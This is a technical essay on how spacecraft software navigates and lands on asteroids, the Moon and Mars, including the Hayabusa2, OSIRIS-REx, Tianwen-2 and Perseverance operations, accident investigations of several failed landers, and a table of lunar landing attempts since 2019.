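For the second landing, the team wanted subsurface material that the mission had exposed by blasting an artificial crater. Controllers doubted that the ground nearby was clear enough, but close-up pictures from an aborted descent changed their minds (*Hayabusa2 drops target marker at asteroid Ryugu*, 2019). On 11 July 2019, the spacecraft touched down about 60 cm from its aiming point, in an area 7 m wide. It detected the contact by itself when its sampling tube bent and changed the reading of a laser rangefinder (JAXA, *Hayabusa2 reporter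 briefing*, 2019). The mission collected 5.4 g in all, more than fifty times its target.

### Bennu: steering by landmarks

Astronomers had studied Bennu, an asteroid about 500 m across, with radar and infrared telescopes before OSIRIS-REx launched in 2016. *OSIRIS-REx Operational Key Decision Points* (Burns and Lauretta, 2025) reports that the radar model of Bennu's shape proved accurate. Astronomers estimated the size of the surface grains from how quickly the surface warmed and cooled. Sand changes temperature faster than solid rock, and Bennu's temperature changed quickly, so the team expected large beach-like areas. Engineers designed a sampler that could take in pieces up to 2 cm across.

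When OSIRIS-REx reached the asteroid Bennu in late 2018, it found boulders everywhere, although its designers had planned for sand. *Near-zero cohesion and loose packing of Bennu's near subsurface* (Walsh, Ballouz and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that some of the boulders are up to about 55% empty space. Porous rock conducts heat poorly, so its surface warms and cools quickly, as sand does. This probably explains why the designers misinterpreted the temperature measurements, which were correct but could have come from either sand or porous boulders.

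OSIRIS-REx was required to touch down within 25 m of a chosen point. Before the sampling, Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues wrote in *Revisiting OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Performance Given the Realities of Asteroid Bennu* that the largest safe areas had a radius of 8 m. Burns and Lauretta later put the radius at 4 m.

The original guidance system measured altitude with a laser. Over such rough ground, the altitude readings would have jumped as the spacecraft passed each large boulder, and they gave no direct information about sideways position. The team therefore switched to Natural Feature Tracking, which compares camera images with a catalogue of landmarks that people on Earth built from a detailed model of Bennu's shape. During the descent, the software looked for each landmark at its predicted place in the image. If a boulder appeared to the left of that place, the spacecraft was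 further right than estimated, and a Kalman filter corrected the estimate.

Norman, Miller and colleagues call this the first use of natural terrain features for autonomous optical navigation of this kind in *Autonomous Navigation Performance Using Natural Feature Tracking*. The mission had the system only because the laser was running late during construction, and engineers wanted a backup in case it did not arrive in time. Nobody had foreseen that boulders would make the system necessary. It was a useful backup because it worked on a different principle from the laser.

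The navigators also reduced the expected error by studying how the spacecraft flew. Bennu's gravity is so weak that they had to model forces such as the pressure of sunlight, the heat radiating from the asteroid and the push of the spacecraft's radio beam. They also replaced cautious guesses about the thrusters with measurements from flight. These and other improvements cut the expected landing error from 17–20 m to 6–8 m, depending on the site. Part of the gain came from no longer assuming that one thruster had failed. If one had, the navigators would have had to recalculate the error.

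### A map of places not to touch

The expected error was still at least as large as the safe area, so engineers sent the spacecraft a software patch with a hazard map marking where contact might cause damage. Their simulations showed that the spacecraft could tip by up to 25 degrees on contact, so the map included spots where the spacecraft might tip into a boulder as it backed away.

At 5 m above the surface, the software predicted where the spacecraft would touch down and how uncertain that prediction was. It then added up the probabilities of touching down in each area mapped as hazardous. If the total exceeded a threshold that people had set, the spacecraft would fire its thrusters and leave, a manoeuvre called a wave-off.

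The prediction had a three-sigma error of at most 1.27 m, or a standard deviation of about 0.42 m. If errors are normally distributed and the predicted point is 1 m from the straight edge of a hazardous area, the chance of landing in that area is about 0.9%. At half a metre, it is about 12%. With a threshold of 5%, the spacecraft would continue in the first case and leave in the second.

The team could now judge a site by

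*P*(success) = 1 − *P*(wave-off) − *P*(unsafe contact)

instead of requiring the whole error ellipse to fit inside a safe area. At a site named Nightingale, the estimated chance of a wave-off was just under 8%. The engineers set the threshold so that the chance of unsafe contact would be 0.5%, which left a chance of success of about 92%. A wave-off would cost months of work, but it would leave a healthy spacecraft.

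Another site, Osprey, was about a tenth as likely to cause a wave-off but had less of the fine material that the sampler could collect. Most of the mission's planning board preferred Nightingale, but a minority thought the spacecraft would probably get enough material wherever it touched the surface and that the estimates of fine material relied on assumptions nobody could check. The lead scientist and the project manager chose Nightingale, and a senior NASA official agreed. Software could not have settled this question, because it depended on how much the mission valued a sample over touching down on the first attempt and how much people trusted the model.

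After two rehearsals in April and August 2020, the descent took place on 20 October. The spacecraft left orbit and spent about four hours approaching a point 125 m above the site, where the software corrected the planned manoeuvres. Ten minutes later, at 50 m, another burn matched the spacecraft's sideways speed to the asteroid's rotation. Contact came 11 minutes later, by the timetable in OSIRIS-REx's *TAG Technical Poster* (2020). A signal took more than half an hour to reach Earth and return, so people could not have helped during those last 21 minutes. The spacecraft passed the check at 5 m and touched down within 1 m of its target, according to Mario, Miller and colleagues in *Development and flight performance of the autonomous navigation*.

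### A surface that barely resisted

The sampler met the ground at 10 cm per second. In the first 0.6 to 0.7 seconds it sank 6 to 7 cm, almost as far as it would have moved through empty space. Walsh and colleagues found that the force on it never exceeded 10 to 15 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water on Earth. They compared this with simulations in which the force on the sampler depended on its speed *U*, the density of the ground *ρ* and the steepest angle *φ* at which the material can rest:

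*F* = 0.62 · tan *φ* · *ρ* · *U*^(4/3), in SI units.

With an angle of 40 degrees, the measured force implies a density of 440 to 600 kg per cubic metre, about half the average for the whole asteroid. Gravity on Bennu is too weak to compact the top layer, and the grains barely stick together. In simulations of densely packed ground, the force exceeded 60 newtons, and the sampler usually stopped within a few centimetres.

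Pictures from orbit had not shown how soft the ground was, and the software did not work it out during contact. The design protected the spacecraft by limiting contact to a few seconds. *Mobilization of Unconsolidated Granular Material on Asteroid (101955) Bennu by Spacecraft Interaction* (Bierhaus, Songer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sampler released its gas about one second after contact and the thrusters fired at 6.1 seconds. The spacecraft kept sinking for another 1.9 seconds, until the sampler was nearly half a metre deep, and then rose. The escape burn worked because engineers had made it strong enough for the worst kinds of contact they had considered.

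Bennu produced two other surprises that people on Earth had time to deal with. In January 2019, the team discovered that the asteroid was throwing particles into space. They used images to estimate the particles' number and speed, concluded that the risk was small, and kept the spacecraft in orbit. After the spacecraft collected its sample, images showed material leaking past a flap that a rock had wedged open, which had never happened in ground tests. The team had planned to spin the spacecraft to weigh the sample, but cancelled the spin because it would have shaken more material loose. They stored the sample early, and 121.6 g reached Earth in 2023, just over twice the 60 g the mission required.

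### Kamoʻoalewa: deciding as the mission went along

Tianwen-2 reached the asteroid Kamoʻoalewa, also called 2016 HO3, in July 2026. Kamoʻoalewa orbits the Sun but stays near Earth, and it is the smallest body from which any spacecraft has collected a sample. GeekRadar's *Tianwen-2 collects its first sample from the asteroid* (2026) gives its rotation period as about 28 minutes, which is nearly 13 degrees a minute. If controllers steered by a picture two minutes old, the surface would already have turned by about 26 degrees.

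The spin also makes the surface an unusual place to touch. Gravity can hold loose material on the equator of a spherical body of density *ρ* only if the body takes longer to turn than

√(3π/*Gρ*),

where *G* is the gravitational constant. For a density of 2,500 kg per cubic metre, that is about two hours. Kamoʻoalewa spins more than four times as fast, so a loose stone at its equator would drift away unless something besides gravity held it. A probe couldn't simply rest there either. Whitt (2026), in *China collects asteroid sample from 2016 HO3 Kamo'oalewa*, reports that the asteroid looks less like a pile of rubble than others and may be closer to a single chunk.

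The Tianwen-2 team surveyed the asteroid from different heights for five months, measuring its rotation, shape and surface. They tested their sampling plan in simulations on Earth and by sending the probe down to several altitudes. People's Daily Online's *China's Tianwen-2 probe conducts first asteroid sampling* (2026) describes the team's policy as probing while the spacecraft flew and making decisions as the operation unfolded. On 5 December 2026, the probe used its own navigation and control to match the asteroid's rotation from 30 m above the surface, and lined itself up with the sampling site. It then descended vertically, gathered material with brushes and jets of gas, and lifted off. A video from the probe confirmed that it had collected a sample.

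The mission may take more samples before it leaves in April 2027, and a capsule should bring the samples to Earth by the end of that year. For now, this mission provides weaker evidence than the earlier two. The Chinese space agency has confirmed the outcome, but the news reports don't give the landing error, the software's abort limits, or how the surface differed from what the designers expected.

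### How Perseverance drives itself

An asteroid probe makes one carefully prepared descent at a time, while a rover drives onto new ground every few metres. Perseverance's onboard planner schedules its drives, but separate navigation software steers the rover between waypoints chosen by people or, in two cases, by Claude.

The software measures the ground with two cameras side by side. A rock appears in a slightly different place in each image. If the cameras are a distance *b* apart, their focal length is *f* pixels and the rock shifts by *s* pixels, the rock's distance is

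*fb*/*s*.

With cameras 0.4 m apart and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a rock that shifts by 80 pixels between the two images is 10 m away, and one that shifts by 20 pixels is 40 m away. An error of half a pixel changes the first distance by about 6 cm but the second by about a metre. The rover therefore has to keep taking new pictures as it drives.

From these distances, the software builds a grid of heights. For each of many possible paths across the grid, it estimates how far the rover would tilt and whether its body would clear the rocks. It rejects any path that breaks a limit or enters a zone people have marked as forbidden, and scores the others, with lower scores being better. A direct path of 10 m might get a penalty of 6 for rough ground, for a total score of 16, while a smooth detour of 13 m would score only 13. The rover would start along the detour, take more pictures and repeat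 the calculation. If it finds no acceptable path, it stops and waits for people to help.

It also compares successive pictures to measure how far it has really moved, a method called visual odometry. The slip is

1 − (distance moved)/(distance the wheels turned),

and the rover stops if the slip is too high. Maimone, Verma and colleagues, in *Roving on the Edge*, report that Perseverance had driven over 42.3 km by December 2025, using visual odometry for more than 99% of it. On its longest day, it drove 411.7 m, avoiding obstacles by itself for 403 m.

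The rover's reported share of autonomous driving is over 90%, but the breakdown by driving mode shows that it avoided obstacles on its own for about 75% of the distance and directly followed a path sent from Earth for about 23%. It was slightly faster when driving itself, at 93 m an hour compared with 82, although drivers may have used direct commands on harder ground.

### Climbing the crater rim

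Between September 2024 and December 2025, Perseverance climbed the rim of Jezero Crater and explored the land beyond. The team expected an easy start at Summerland Trail, a slope of 15 to 20 degrees that looked like ground Mars rovers had crossed before, but the soil turned out to be much looser. Drives repeatedly ended early because the rover slipped too much, even after the team raised the slip limits.

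The rover could detect that it was slipping, but people worked out how to respond. They noticed rocks poking through the soil on the northern side and guessed that the ground there would be firmer. To reach it, they had the rover drive across the slope, backwards, and sometimes both at once. They also added tables to the navigation software so that the rover could keep driving itself when slip exceeded 50%. The rover reached the top after about three weeks. At a later site, Midtoya, slip exceeded 94%, so 10 m of wheel motion moved the rover less than 60 cm. The scientists gave up on the bedrock they had hoped to study there.

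Near the highest point of the climb, the ground was so featureless that visual odometry had nothing to track. It failed 34 times over 75 m, which ended two drives. The ground was firm, however, and the rover's designers had established that it could free itself even after its wheels had turned through 20 m without moving it forward. For the next drive, the team switched off the usual response to these failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 m. After 26 m, the rover reached ground with more visible detail and visual odometry worked again.

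Over the whole mission, visual odometry has succeeded 99.83% of the time, but 42% of its failures occurred in those 75 m, less than 0.2% of the distance driven. An average success rate therefore poorly predicts how software will perform on new ground, because failures cluster where the ground differs from what came before.

The limits could also be too strict. When the rover landed in 2021, its software refused any path that would tilt it by more than 16 degrees. Engineers had based that limit on the worst performance of a test rover in pure sand. The limit allowed nearly all the driving on the crater floor for three years. Then, from late March to late May 2024, the rover could not drive itself because the slopes were too steep or the rocks too dense.

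A team on Earth used simulations to check which limits they could safely relax. During the climb, Perseverance became the first Mars rover to attempt slopes above 20 degrees under its own navigation. Changes to the software took longer, and the rover began using a new version in August 2025, about 17 months after the trouble started. Engineers had removed motors from the test rover on Earth for another study, so they couldn't finish testing some of the new features and left them switched off.

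Another new ability will let the rover find its position by matching its own pictures to a map made from orbit, so that it can drive for kilometres on a single plan. The software runs on a commercial processor that is more than 20 times as fast as the main computers but has developed at least 46 unreliable bits of memory. It avoids the known bad areas, repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two runs agree to within about 10 cm. In its first full use, in February 2026, the first run failed and the next two agreed.

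### Slow learning on Earth, fast decisions aboard

In all these cases, people studied the surface for weeks or months, and software then used what they had learned to make decisions within seconds or minutes. The surveys before the first touchdown lasted about 8 months at Ryugu, 22 at Bennu and 5 at Kamoʻoalewa. This division of work fits the rule about the available time *T*.

People also made nearly all the changes that made these missions work, including the hazard map, the pinpoint landing method and the new slip limits, as they had in most of the rescues Ono and colleagues cite. The onboard software controlled a narrow choice that people had defined and rehearsed, such as whether to touch a particular patch of ground.

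The record consists of only four touchdown attempts, two by Hayabusa2 and one by each of the other two probes. All four collected material, but that would happen about 5% of the time even if each attempt had only a 47% chance of success. Most of the detailed accounts also come from the teams that ran the missions. These cases are better evidence of how surveys helped than of how often the approach will succeed.

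A survey also has to detect the condition that matters. Camera images showed the boulders on Ryugu and Bennu, but they did not show that Bennu's surface gave way almost as easily as a fluid, or that Summerland Trail was slippery. Bierhaus and colleagues suggest that a spacecraft could test the surface of a small body without touching it, by descending, firing its thrusters at the ground and observing how the material moves. OSIRIS-REx, now called OSIRIS-APEX, could try this at the asteroid Apophis, which it will reach in 2029.

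Until then, safety depends on being able to leave. OSIRIS-REx needed a burn of only 0.7 metres per second to escape Bennu. A lander just above the Moon would need about 1,700 metres per second to return to orbit, more than 2,000 times as much.

### When there is no time for a survey

A probe flying past its target doesn't have time for people to study its first good pictures and send instructions. Suppose it approaches a small world about as far away as Neptune at 14 km per second, and its camera can see useful detail from 400,000 km. It will pass the target just under eight hours after reaching that range, but a signal takes more than eight hours to travel to Earth and back.

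Engineers have two ways to photograph a target whose exact position is unknown, and neither lets them learn from a first attempt. They can plan fixed observations that cover every place the target might be. If its position is uncertain by three times its own width in each direction, they need a grid of 49 pictures instead of one. Alternatively, the software can find the target and point the camera. This leaves time for more useful pictures, but all of them could be lost if the software follows the wrong object.

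Fast decisions can be enough if the task is simple. When NASA's DART probe deliberately hit the asteroid Dimorphos in 2022, its camera could not distinguish the target from a larger companion until about an hour before impact. The software then picked out Dimorphos and steered into it. Almost any point on the surface would do, so the software did not have to find a safe place to touch.

Landers that get only one pass can sometimes use a survey by another spacecraft. While landing in 2021, Perseverance compared pictures of the ground with a map made from orbit and steered toward a safer spot. The method was the same as at Bennu, except that a different mission had done the slow mapping years earlier. Several failures on the Moon have shown that a map alone does not guarantee a safe landing, and many worlds have no map detailed enough to show a boulder.

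A lander approaching an unmapped surface has to find hazards as it descends. Its sensors may measure slopes and rocks in the seconds available, but not whether a smooth surface will support its weight. Designers have to prepare for a weak surface beforehand, with wide feet or a body that can survive sinking or tipping. When the European probe Huygens descended to Saturn's moon Titan in 2005, its designers did not know whether it would reach solid ground or liquid. They had planned it mainly to study the atmosphere on the way down, so it would finish most of its work before landing.

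## Accident investigations: landings and flights lost to a wrong assumption

The teams at Ryugu and Bennu had months to find out where their expectations were wrong, but a lander making its only descent has minutes. If its software relies on a mistaken assumption, people may learn of the mistake only after it has crashed. Between 2016 and 2025, four vehicles crashed and two toppled over in accidents that their operators later explained in public. The operators variously blamed ground that the software could not interpret, broken hardware, and mistakes in testing and preparation. Most of the accidents had more than one cause.

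### Schiaparelli: a negative altitude

The European Space Agency (ESA) built a capsule called Schiaparelli to practise landing on Mars. On 19 October 2016 it hit the surface at about 150 metres per second. ESA's inspector general chaired an inquiry board with members from several space agencies and universities. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) traces the crash to a parachute that shook the capsule harder than engineers had predicted.

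Schiaparelli's gyroscopes measured how fast the capsule was turning, and its software added up the turns to estimate which way it was pointing. When the parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, the capsule swung back and forth about two and a half times a second. One gyroscope reached its maximum reading and raised a warning flag. Engineers had expected the flag to clear after 15 milliseconds, but it stayed on for much longer, and while it was on, the software calculated as if the capsule were turning steadily in one direction at the maximum rate. If that rate were 150 degrees per second, 15 milliseconds would have added an error of about 2 degrees. The actual error reached about 165 degrees, so the software's estimate had the capsule almost upside down.

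The error did no harm for nearly a minute, until the radar altimeter switched on. The radar measured the distance *r* to the ground along the capsule's axis. The software converted this to an altitude *h* using the capsule's angle from the vertical, *θ*:

*h* = *r* cos *θ*.

When a capsule hangs straight down, cos *θ* is 1, so the altitude equals the distance. At 165 degrees, cos *θ* is −0.97, so a distance of 4 km to the ground gave a calculated altitude of −3.9 km.

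The software compared the radar's altitude with its running estimate and correctly found that the two disagreed. Its designers had assumed that only a radar fault could cause such a disagreement. Because the capsule couldn't land without the radar, they had programmed the software to use it anyway once the check had failed for five seconds. The radar was working properly, and no part of the program checked the angle.

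The software released the parachute because its negative altitude estimate was below the release height. It then fired the engines for three seconds and shut them down because its estimate of the capsule's energy was already below the cut-off. For each kilogram, height contributes *gh* to the energy and speed contributes *v*²/2. At −3.6 km on Mars, the height term is about −13,000 joules, while even a speed of 100 metres per second would add only 5,000. The capsule fell the remaining 3.7 km in 34 seconds.

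The board found failures at several earlier stages. The parachute model left out the way a canopy's area pulses at supersonic speed. When JPL ran a more detailed model after the crash, many of the simulated capsules exceeded the gyroscope's limit. When the unit was delivered, nobody measured how long the flag lasted, and nobody tested the unit at its limit afterwards. The project was also short of money and had given up its backup electronics. The board recommended simple checks, such as rejecting any altitude below zero or any fall from 3.7 km to below ground within a second. Tolker-Nielsen adds that the software could have used the radar to work out which way was up, and the craft might still have landed safely.

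People on Earth were too far away to help, but a crew would have had about 85 seconds between the gyroscope error and the release of the parachute, several times as long as the takeover budget in the earlier example. Anyone hanging under the parachute could have felt which way was down and seen that the display was wrong. Even after the engines stopped, a pilot might have saved the lander by restarting them within about 25 seconds, if enough fuel remained. The nine engines together produced 3,600 newtons, enough to slow a 280 kg lander by about 9 metres per second squared after allowing for Martian gravity. At that rate, they could have stopped it from 150 metres per second in about 1.2 km. This is one of the two accidents described here in which a person aboard would have had the best chance of saving the vehicle, provided that the controls bypassed the false estimate.

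### HAKUTO-R Mission 1: a true reading rejected

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft in the Moon's Atlas Crater on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. For most of the descent, the altitude the software calculated from motion sensors agreed with the reading from a laser rangefinder. When the lander crossed the crater rim, the rangefinder reading rose by about 3 km. According to ispace (2023), the software treated the jump as a sensor fault and stopped using the rangefinder.

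Ryo Ujiie, the company's chief technology officer, told reporters that engineers had added this outlier test "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure", SpaceNews reports. But the rangefinder was correct. When the software estimated that the altitude was zero, the lander was still about 5 km up. The rim accounts for about 3 km of that error. The other 2 km presumably built up afterwards, since motion sensors drift when nothing corrects them.

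The lander kept descending at about 1 metre per second, slowly enough for a gentle touchdown. At that speed, it would have needed 83 minutes to reach the ground. It ran out of fuel long before then, fell freely, and hit the surface at more than 100 metres per second.

Orbiters had already mapped the crater rim in detail, but the engineers had tested the landing mainly for Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. ispace changed the site after its main design review in February 2021 because it wanted one that offered more to its customers. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129* that the company settled on the final target only a month before launch. ispace accepts that its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain along the new route. Draper, an American engineering company, developed the landing software, but Ujiie said that the fault lay in the requirements ispace had given Draper.

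A pilot with a window would have seen the rim pass and the ground drop away, and would have had minutes to act. From 5 km up, a lander with an engine thrust of twice its weight could fall halfway and then brake to a stop. The engine would have to supply a total speed change of about 180 metres per second, which takes as much fuel as hovering for just under two minutes. The lander therefore could not have been saved once it had less than about two minutes of hovering fuel left.

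Controllers on Earth might also have saved the lander. They stayed in contact with it until it crashed, and a signal takes only a few seconds to travel to the Moon and back. They would have needed to notice that an engine was still firing at a reported altitude of zero, and to have a command ready to make the software accept the rangefinder's readings again. The case for human intervention was at least as strong here as for Schiaparelli.

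### Resilience: a reading that came too late

ispace's second lander, Resilience, crashed on 6 June 2025. This time the rangefinder really did fail. It produced no altitude until the lander was less than half a mile (800 m) up, Sookdeo (2025), in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*, reports. By then the lander was going too fast. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* puts the last telemetry at an altitude of 193 m and a speed of 42 metres per second, and the lander hit the ground about five seconds later.

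ispace (2025) ruled out the landing software, the engines and the power supply. It found no sign that technicians had mounted the rangefinder at the wrong angle, or that the lander had tilted it away from the ground. That left the instrument itself, which had either deteriorated in flight or never performed as well as engineers expected. The company could not establish which, and *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025) reports that four possible factors remained.

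This was a hardware failure, but earlier choices had made the landing depend heavily on that hardware. The lander had no camera-based sensor that could have measured its height instead. According to Mehta's *Moon Monday #228*, it also carried a different rangefinder from the first mission's because the vendor had discontinued the earlier model. A task force later examined these wider causes and published seven recommendations. ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026) lists navigation by landmarks, better vendor selection, more resources for testing, and using spare fuel to make the landing less risky.

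A crew's best chance would have come while the rangefinder was still silent. A missing reading is easier to notice than a false one, and the pilots could have trained to abort if none appeared by a certain height. Resilience had no way to abort to orbit, but a crewed lander would. By the last telemetry it was too late for anyone. To stop within 193 m from 42 metres per second, the lander would have had to slow by

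42²/(2 × 193) ≈ 4.6 metres per second squared,

on top of cancelling the Moon's gravity. That needs a thrust of nearly four times the lander's weight. With a thrust of twice its weight, it would have needed about 550 m.

The two crashes also show how hard it is to choose a safe response to a strange reading. In 2023, the software treated a working sensor as broken, whereas the crash two years later involved a sensor that had actually failed. If engineers had responded to the first crash by making the software always trust the rangefinder, that change would not have helped in the second.

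### Intuitive Machines: two landers on their sides

The Texas company Intuitive Machines has reached the Moon twice, and both of its landers toppled over. The first, Odysseus, flew the IM-1 mission and landed in February 2024. Its laser altimeter did not work because, according to company officials, engineers had forgotten to release a safety switch before launch. Controllers discovered this in lunar orbit. They delayed the landing by about two hours and changed the software so the lander could use an experimental NASA laser instrument already aboard.

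New code on the Moon lander Odysseus lacked a setting that marked an instrument's readings as valid, so the software ignored them. The lander came down using its cameras and motion sensors, broke a leg, and settled at an angle. It still worked for six days, according to Astronomy's *Intuitive Machines’ IM-2 Moon lander is lying dead in a crater* (2025).

The second lander, Athena, flew on the IM-2 mission and came down near the Moon's south pole on 6 March 2025, about 400 m from its target. *IM-2 Athena Seen Obliquely*, from the team that runs NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter Camera (LROC), reports that the lander hit the surface faster than intended and ended up on its side in a crater 20 m across. Its batteries ran out in less than 13 hours, although the company had planned ten days of work.

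Spaceflight Now's *Intuitive Machines’ CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown* (2025) reports that Steve Altemus, the chief executive, gave three causes on an earnings call. Noise distorted the laser altimeter's readings. Long shadows and dim light made it harder for the landing system to work precisely. The software also had trouble recognising craters, because it compared its camera pictures with images the orbiter had taken from 100 km up, and in such low sunlight the craters looked different from close range.

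Both accidents began with poor information about height and speed. Low gravity also makes a lander easier to tip. Suppose a lander's centre of mass is 2 m above the ground and its feet are 1.5 m out from the centre. If the lander is drifting sideways and a foot catches on a rock, it will fall over when its motion can lift the centre of mass half a metre, to a point directly above the foot. If we treat the mass as a single point, that takes a sideways speed of about 1.6 m/s on the Moon and 3.9 m/s on Earth.

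A pilot aboard Odysseus could have watched the ground in the last seconds and corrected a sideways drift, as the Apollo astronauts did. Judging height by eye is harder on the Moon, where there are no trees or buildings for scale, but a pilot would probably still have improved the odds of a safe landing. The controllers had used the time available before the descent to work on the problem and had nearly solved it.

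It is much less clear that a crew would have saved Athena's landing, because a pilot would have had some of the same difficulty seeing the ground as the cameras did. The Sun at the site never rises more than about 7 degrees above the horizon, so a boulder 1 m high casts a shadow at least 8 m long, and a crater floor can be completely dark. A pilot might have avoided the crater by refusing to land in shadow, but only if there was lit ground nearby and enough fuel to reach it.

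### Ingenuity: too little to track

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made its 72nd and last flight on Mars on 18 January 2024. Its engineers had planned for only five. The flight was a short vertical hop to determine the helicopter's location after an emergency landing on the previous flight. NTD's *NASA Identifies Why Mars Helicopter 'Ingenuity' Crashed on Its Final Flight* reports that it climbed to 40 feet (12 m), hovered for 4.5 seconds, and started down at about 1 metre per second. It was on the ground and out of contact 32 seconds into the flight.

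Like Perseverance, Ingenuity measured its motion by visual odometry, using a downward-facing camera. Engineers had designed this system for flat ground with plenty of texture, but by its last flight the helicopter was among steep sand ripples with few details to follow. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) describes the most likely sequence: the navigation system could not track enough detail, the helicopter touched down on a ripple while moving sideways too fast, and it then pitched and rolled hard enough to damage its rotor blades.

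Without the camera, the software has to estimate speed from the helicopter's accelerometers, and small errors accumulate. If its estimate of the helicopter's tilt is wrong by 1 degree, it will count a small part of Mars's gravity, about 0.065 metres per second squared, as sideways acceleration. After a 12-second descent, the speed estimate would be wrong by almost 0.8 metres per second. Perseverance had the same trouble near the crater rim, but unlike a rover, a helicopter has to land before it can stop.

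The helicopter weighed less than 2 kg and could not have carried a crew, but whether a pilot could have saved it matters for larger aircraft. The descent left about 12 seconds to notice and correct the drift, less than the 18 seconds that the earlier takeover budget assumed for a crew who had only been monitoring. A pilot already flying by hand might have managed it. The horizon would have helped to keep the aircraft level, but people also find it difficult to judge a slow drift over smooth sand. The team had a better chance to prevent the accident before take-off, because they knew that the ground was different from what the designers had assumed. However, a scout could not do its job by staying on the ground, and the helicopter had already flown more than 30 times as far as planned.

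### Terrain, hardware and process

Unmodelled terrain was the main cause of Ingenuity's crash and contributed to Athena's fall. Resilience lost its altimeter to a hardware fault. Odysseus could not use its altimeter because nobody had released a switch, which was a process failure. HAKUTO-R Mission 1 is harder to classify. The terrain was missing from the software's model but was on the maps, so the deeper cause was the late change of site and the incomplete simulations. Schiaparelli's parachute behaved in a way its designers had not modelled, but better testing of the gyroscope would probably have saved the capsule anyway.

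The software on Schiaparelli and HAKUTO-R Mission 1 clearly made a poor decision with the information it had. Both vehicles had a working altimeter and enough evidence aboard to show that it was right, so better reasoning could have prevented the crashes without any new equipment. On the other four vehicles, the information was missing, unreliable or unusable. More sophisticated software might have reacted better, perhaps by braking early, but an independent sensor would have helped more. Only the Schiaparelli and HAKUTO-R accidents are therefore strong evidence that autonomous decision-making failed.

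### Lunar landing attempts since 2019

Investigators study accidents more than successes, so accident reports can make landing by software look worse than it is. This table therefore includes every robotic spacecraft that set out to land on the Moon from January 2019 to early December 2026 and either began a descent or crashed while preparing for one.

| Lander | Date | Outcome | Stated cause of the problem |
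|---|---|---|---|
| Chang'e-4 (China) | January 2019 | Landed on the far side | None |
| Beresheet (SpaceIL, Israel) | April 2019 | Crashed | Motion sensor failed, then a command set off events that stopped the engine |
| Chandrayaan-2 (India) | September 2019 | Crashed | Engines slowed the lander more than planned, and the software could not correct in time |
| Chang'e-5 (China) | December 2020 | Landed and returned samples | None |
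| HAKUTO-R Mission 1 (ispace, Japan) | April 2023 | Crashed | Software rejected correct altitude readings |
| Luna-25 (Russia) | August 2023 | Crashed before its planned descent | Engine ran too long because an accelerometer unit was not switched on |
| Chandrayaan-3 (India) | August 2023 | Landed | None |
| SLIM (Japan) | January 2024 | Landed upside down but worked | Lost one of two main engines |
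| Odysseus, IM-1 (Intuitive Machines, US) | February 2024 | Tipped over, worked for six days | Altimeter disabled by a safety switch |
| Chang'e-6 (China) | June 2024 | Landed on the far side and returned samples | None |
| Blue Ghost 1 (Firefly Aerospace, US) | March 2025 | Landed | None |
| Athena, IM-2 (Intuitive Machines, US) | March 2025 | Tipped over, worked for under 13 hours | Altimeter noise, lighting and crater recognition |
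| Resilience (ispace, Japan) | June 2025 | Crashed | Laser rangefinder fault |

Of the 13 landers, five landed upright and worked, three reached the surface in the wrong position, and five crashed. In four of the other eight attempts, the lander's altitude readings were missing, noisy or rejected. The table leaves out Astrobotic's Peregrine, which had a propulsion failure soon after launch in January 2024 and never attempted to land. The news agency UNB reports one success in seven recent attempts by private companies, which is correct only if Peregrine counts as an attempt.

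Companies succeeded in one of their six attempts in the table, and government agencies in four of seven. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. If every lander had the same chance of success, companies would still get no more than one of the five successes about 18% of the time. The companies also had much smaller budgets, and NASA expected some of the landers it paid for to fail.

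Nobody attempted a robotic landing in 2026. Foust (2026) reports in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* that China postponed Chang'e-7 hours before its planned August launch, and that four American landers due to fly that year had all been delayed. The first of them, Griffin-1, should launch in January 2027, according to *美民間登月任務Griffin-1將啟動 載運數十年來首台美國月球車* (方, 2026).

India's two lunar landing attempts come closest in this record to a before-and-after comparison. Chandrayaan-2 had to reach an area 500 m square, and its software could not turn the lander quickly enough when errors built up. For Chandrayaan-3, engineers started from a list of things that might go wrong. They enlarged the landing area to about 4 km by 2.4 km, added fuel and a sensor that measured speed directly, and changed the software to handle larger errors. Chandrayaan-3 landed successfully. One success can't show which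 change mattered, but nearly all of them helped the lander tolerate errors rather than predict conditions more accurately.

SLIM's landing was not perfect, but it shows that software can also handle a serious unexpected failure. The lander lost an engine about 50 m above the ground and still came down about 55 m from its target.

### What accident reports leave out

After a crash, investigators know which assumption failed, and that makes the mistake look more obvious than it was. Anyone who knows about the rim of Atlas Crater can see that the outlier test needed an exception, but before the flight the engineers had to consider hundreds of possible problems, and a false altimeter reading was a reasonable one to guard against. Investigators can recommend a check for the failure that happened, but they can't easily estimate how many other checks the engineers would also have needed, or how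 many false alarms those would have caused.

Investigators also have to work with whatever data reached Earth. Ingenuity's first pilot, Håvard Grip, told JPL that the team had no black box and that several explanations fitted the evidence. Nobody can take Resilience's rangefinder apart because the wreck is still on the Moon. Schiaparelli's investigators had better data because the capsule transmitted throughout its descent, but they recommended choosing more carefully which measurements to send live.

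Operators usually investigate their own accidents. Intuitive Machines used outside reviewers, but it announced the causes of Athena's fall itself, to investors. ispace lists 12 people on its external task force, but five of them work for ispace or sit on its board, and a sixth works for its partner Draper. The task force also included experts from NASA, JAXA and ESA, and its criticisms of testing and management went further than the company's first account, so the outsiders evidently had some influence. ESA's inquiry was more independent, although ESA's own inspector general led it and only an abridged version is public. Operators who admit fault, as ispace did over its software requirements, are more believable than those who blame a supplier, but outsiders usually can't check either account against the raw data.

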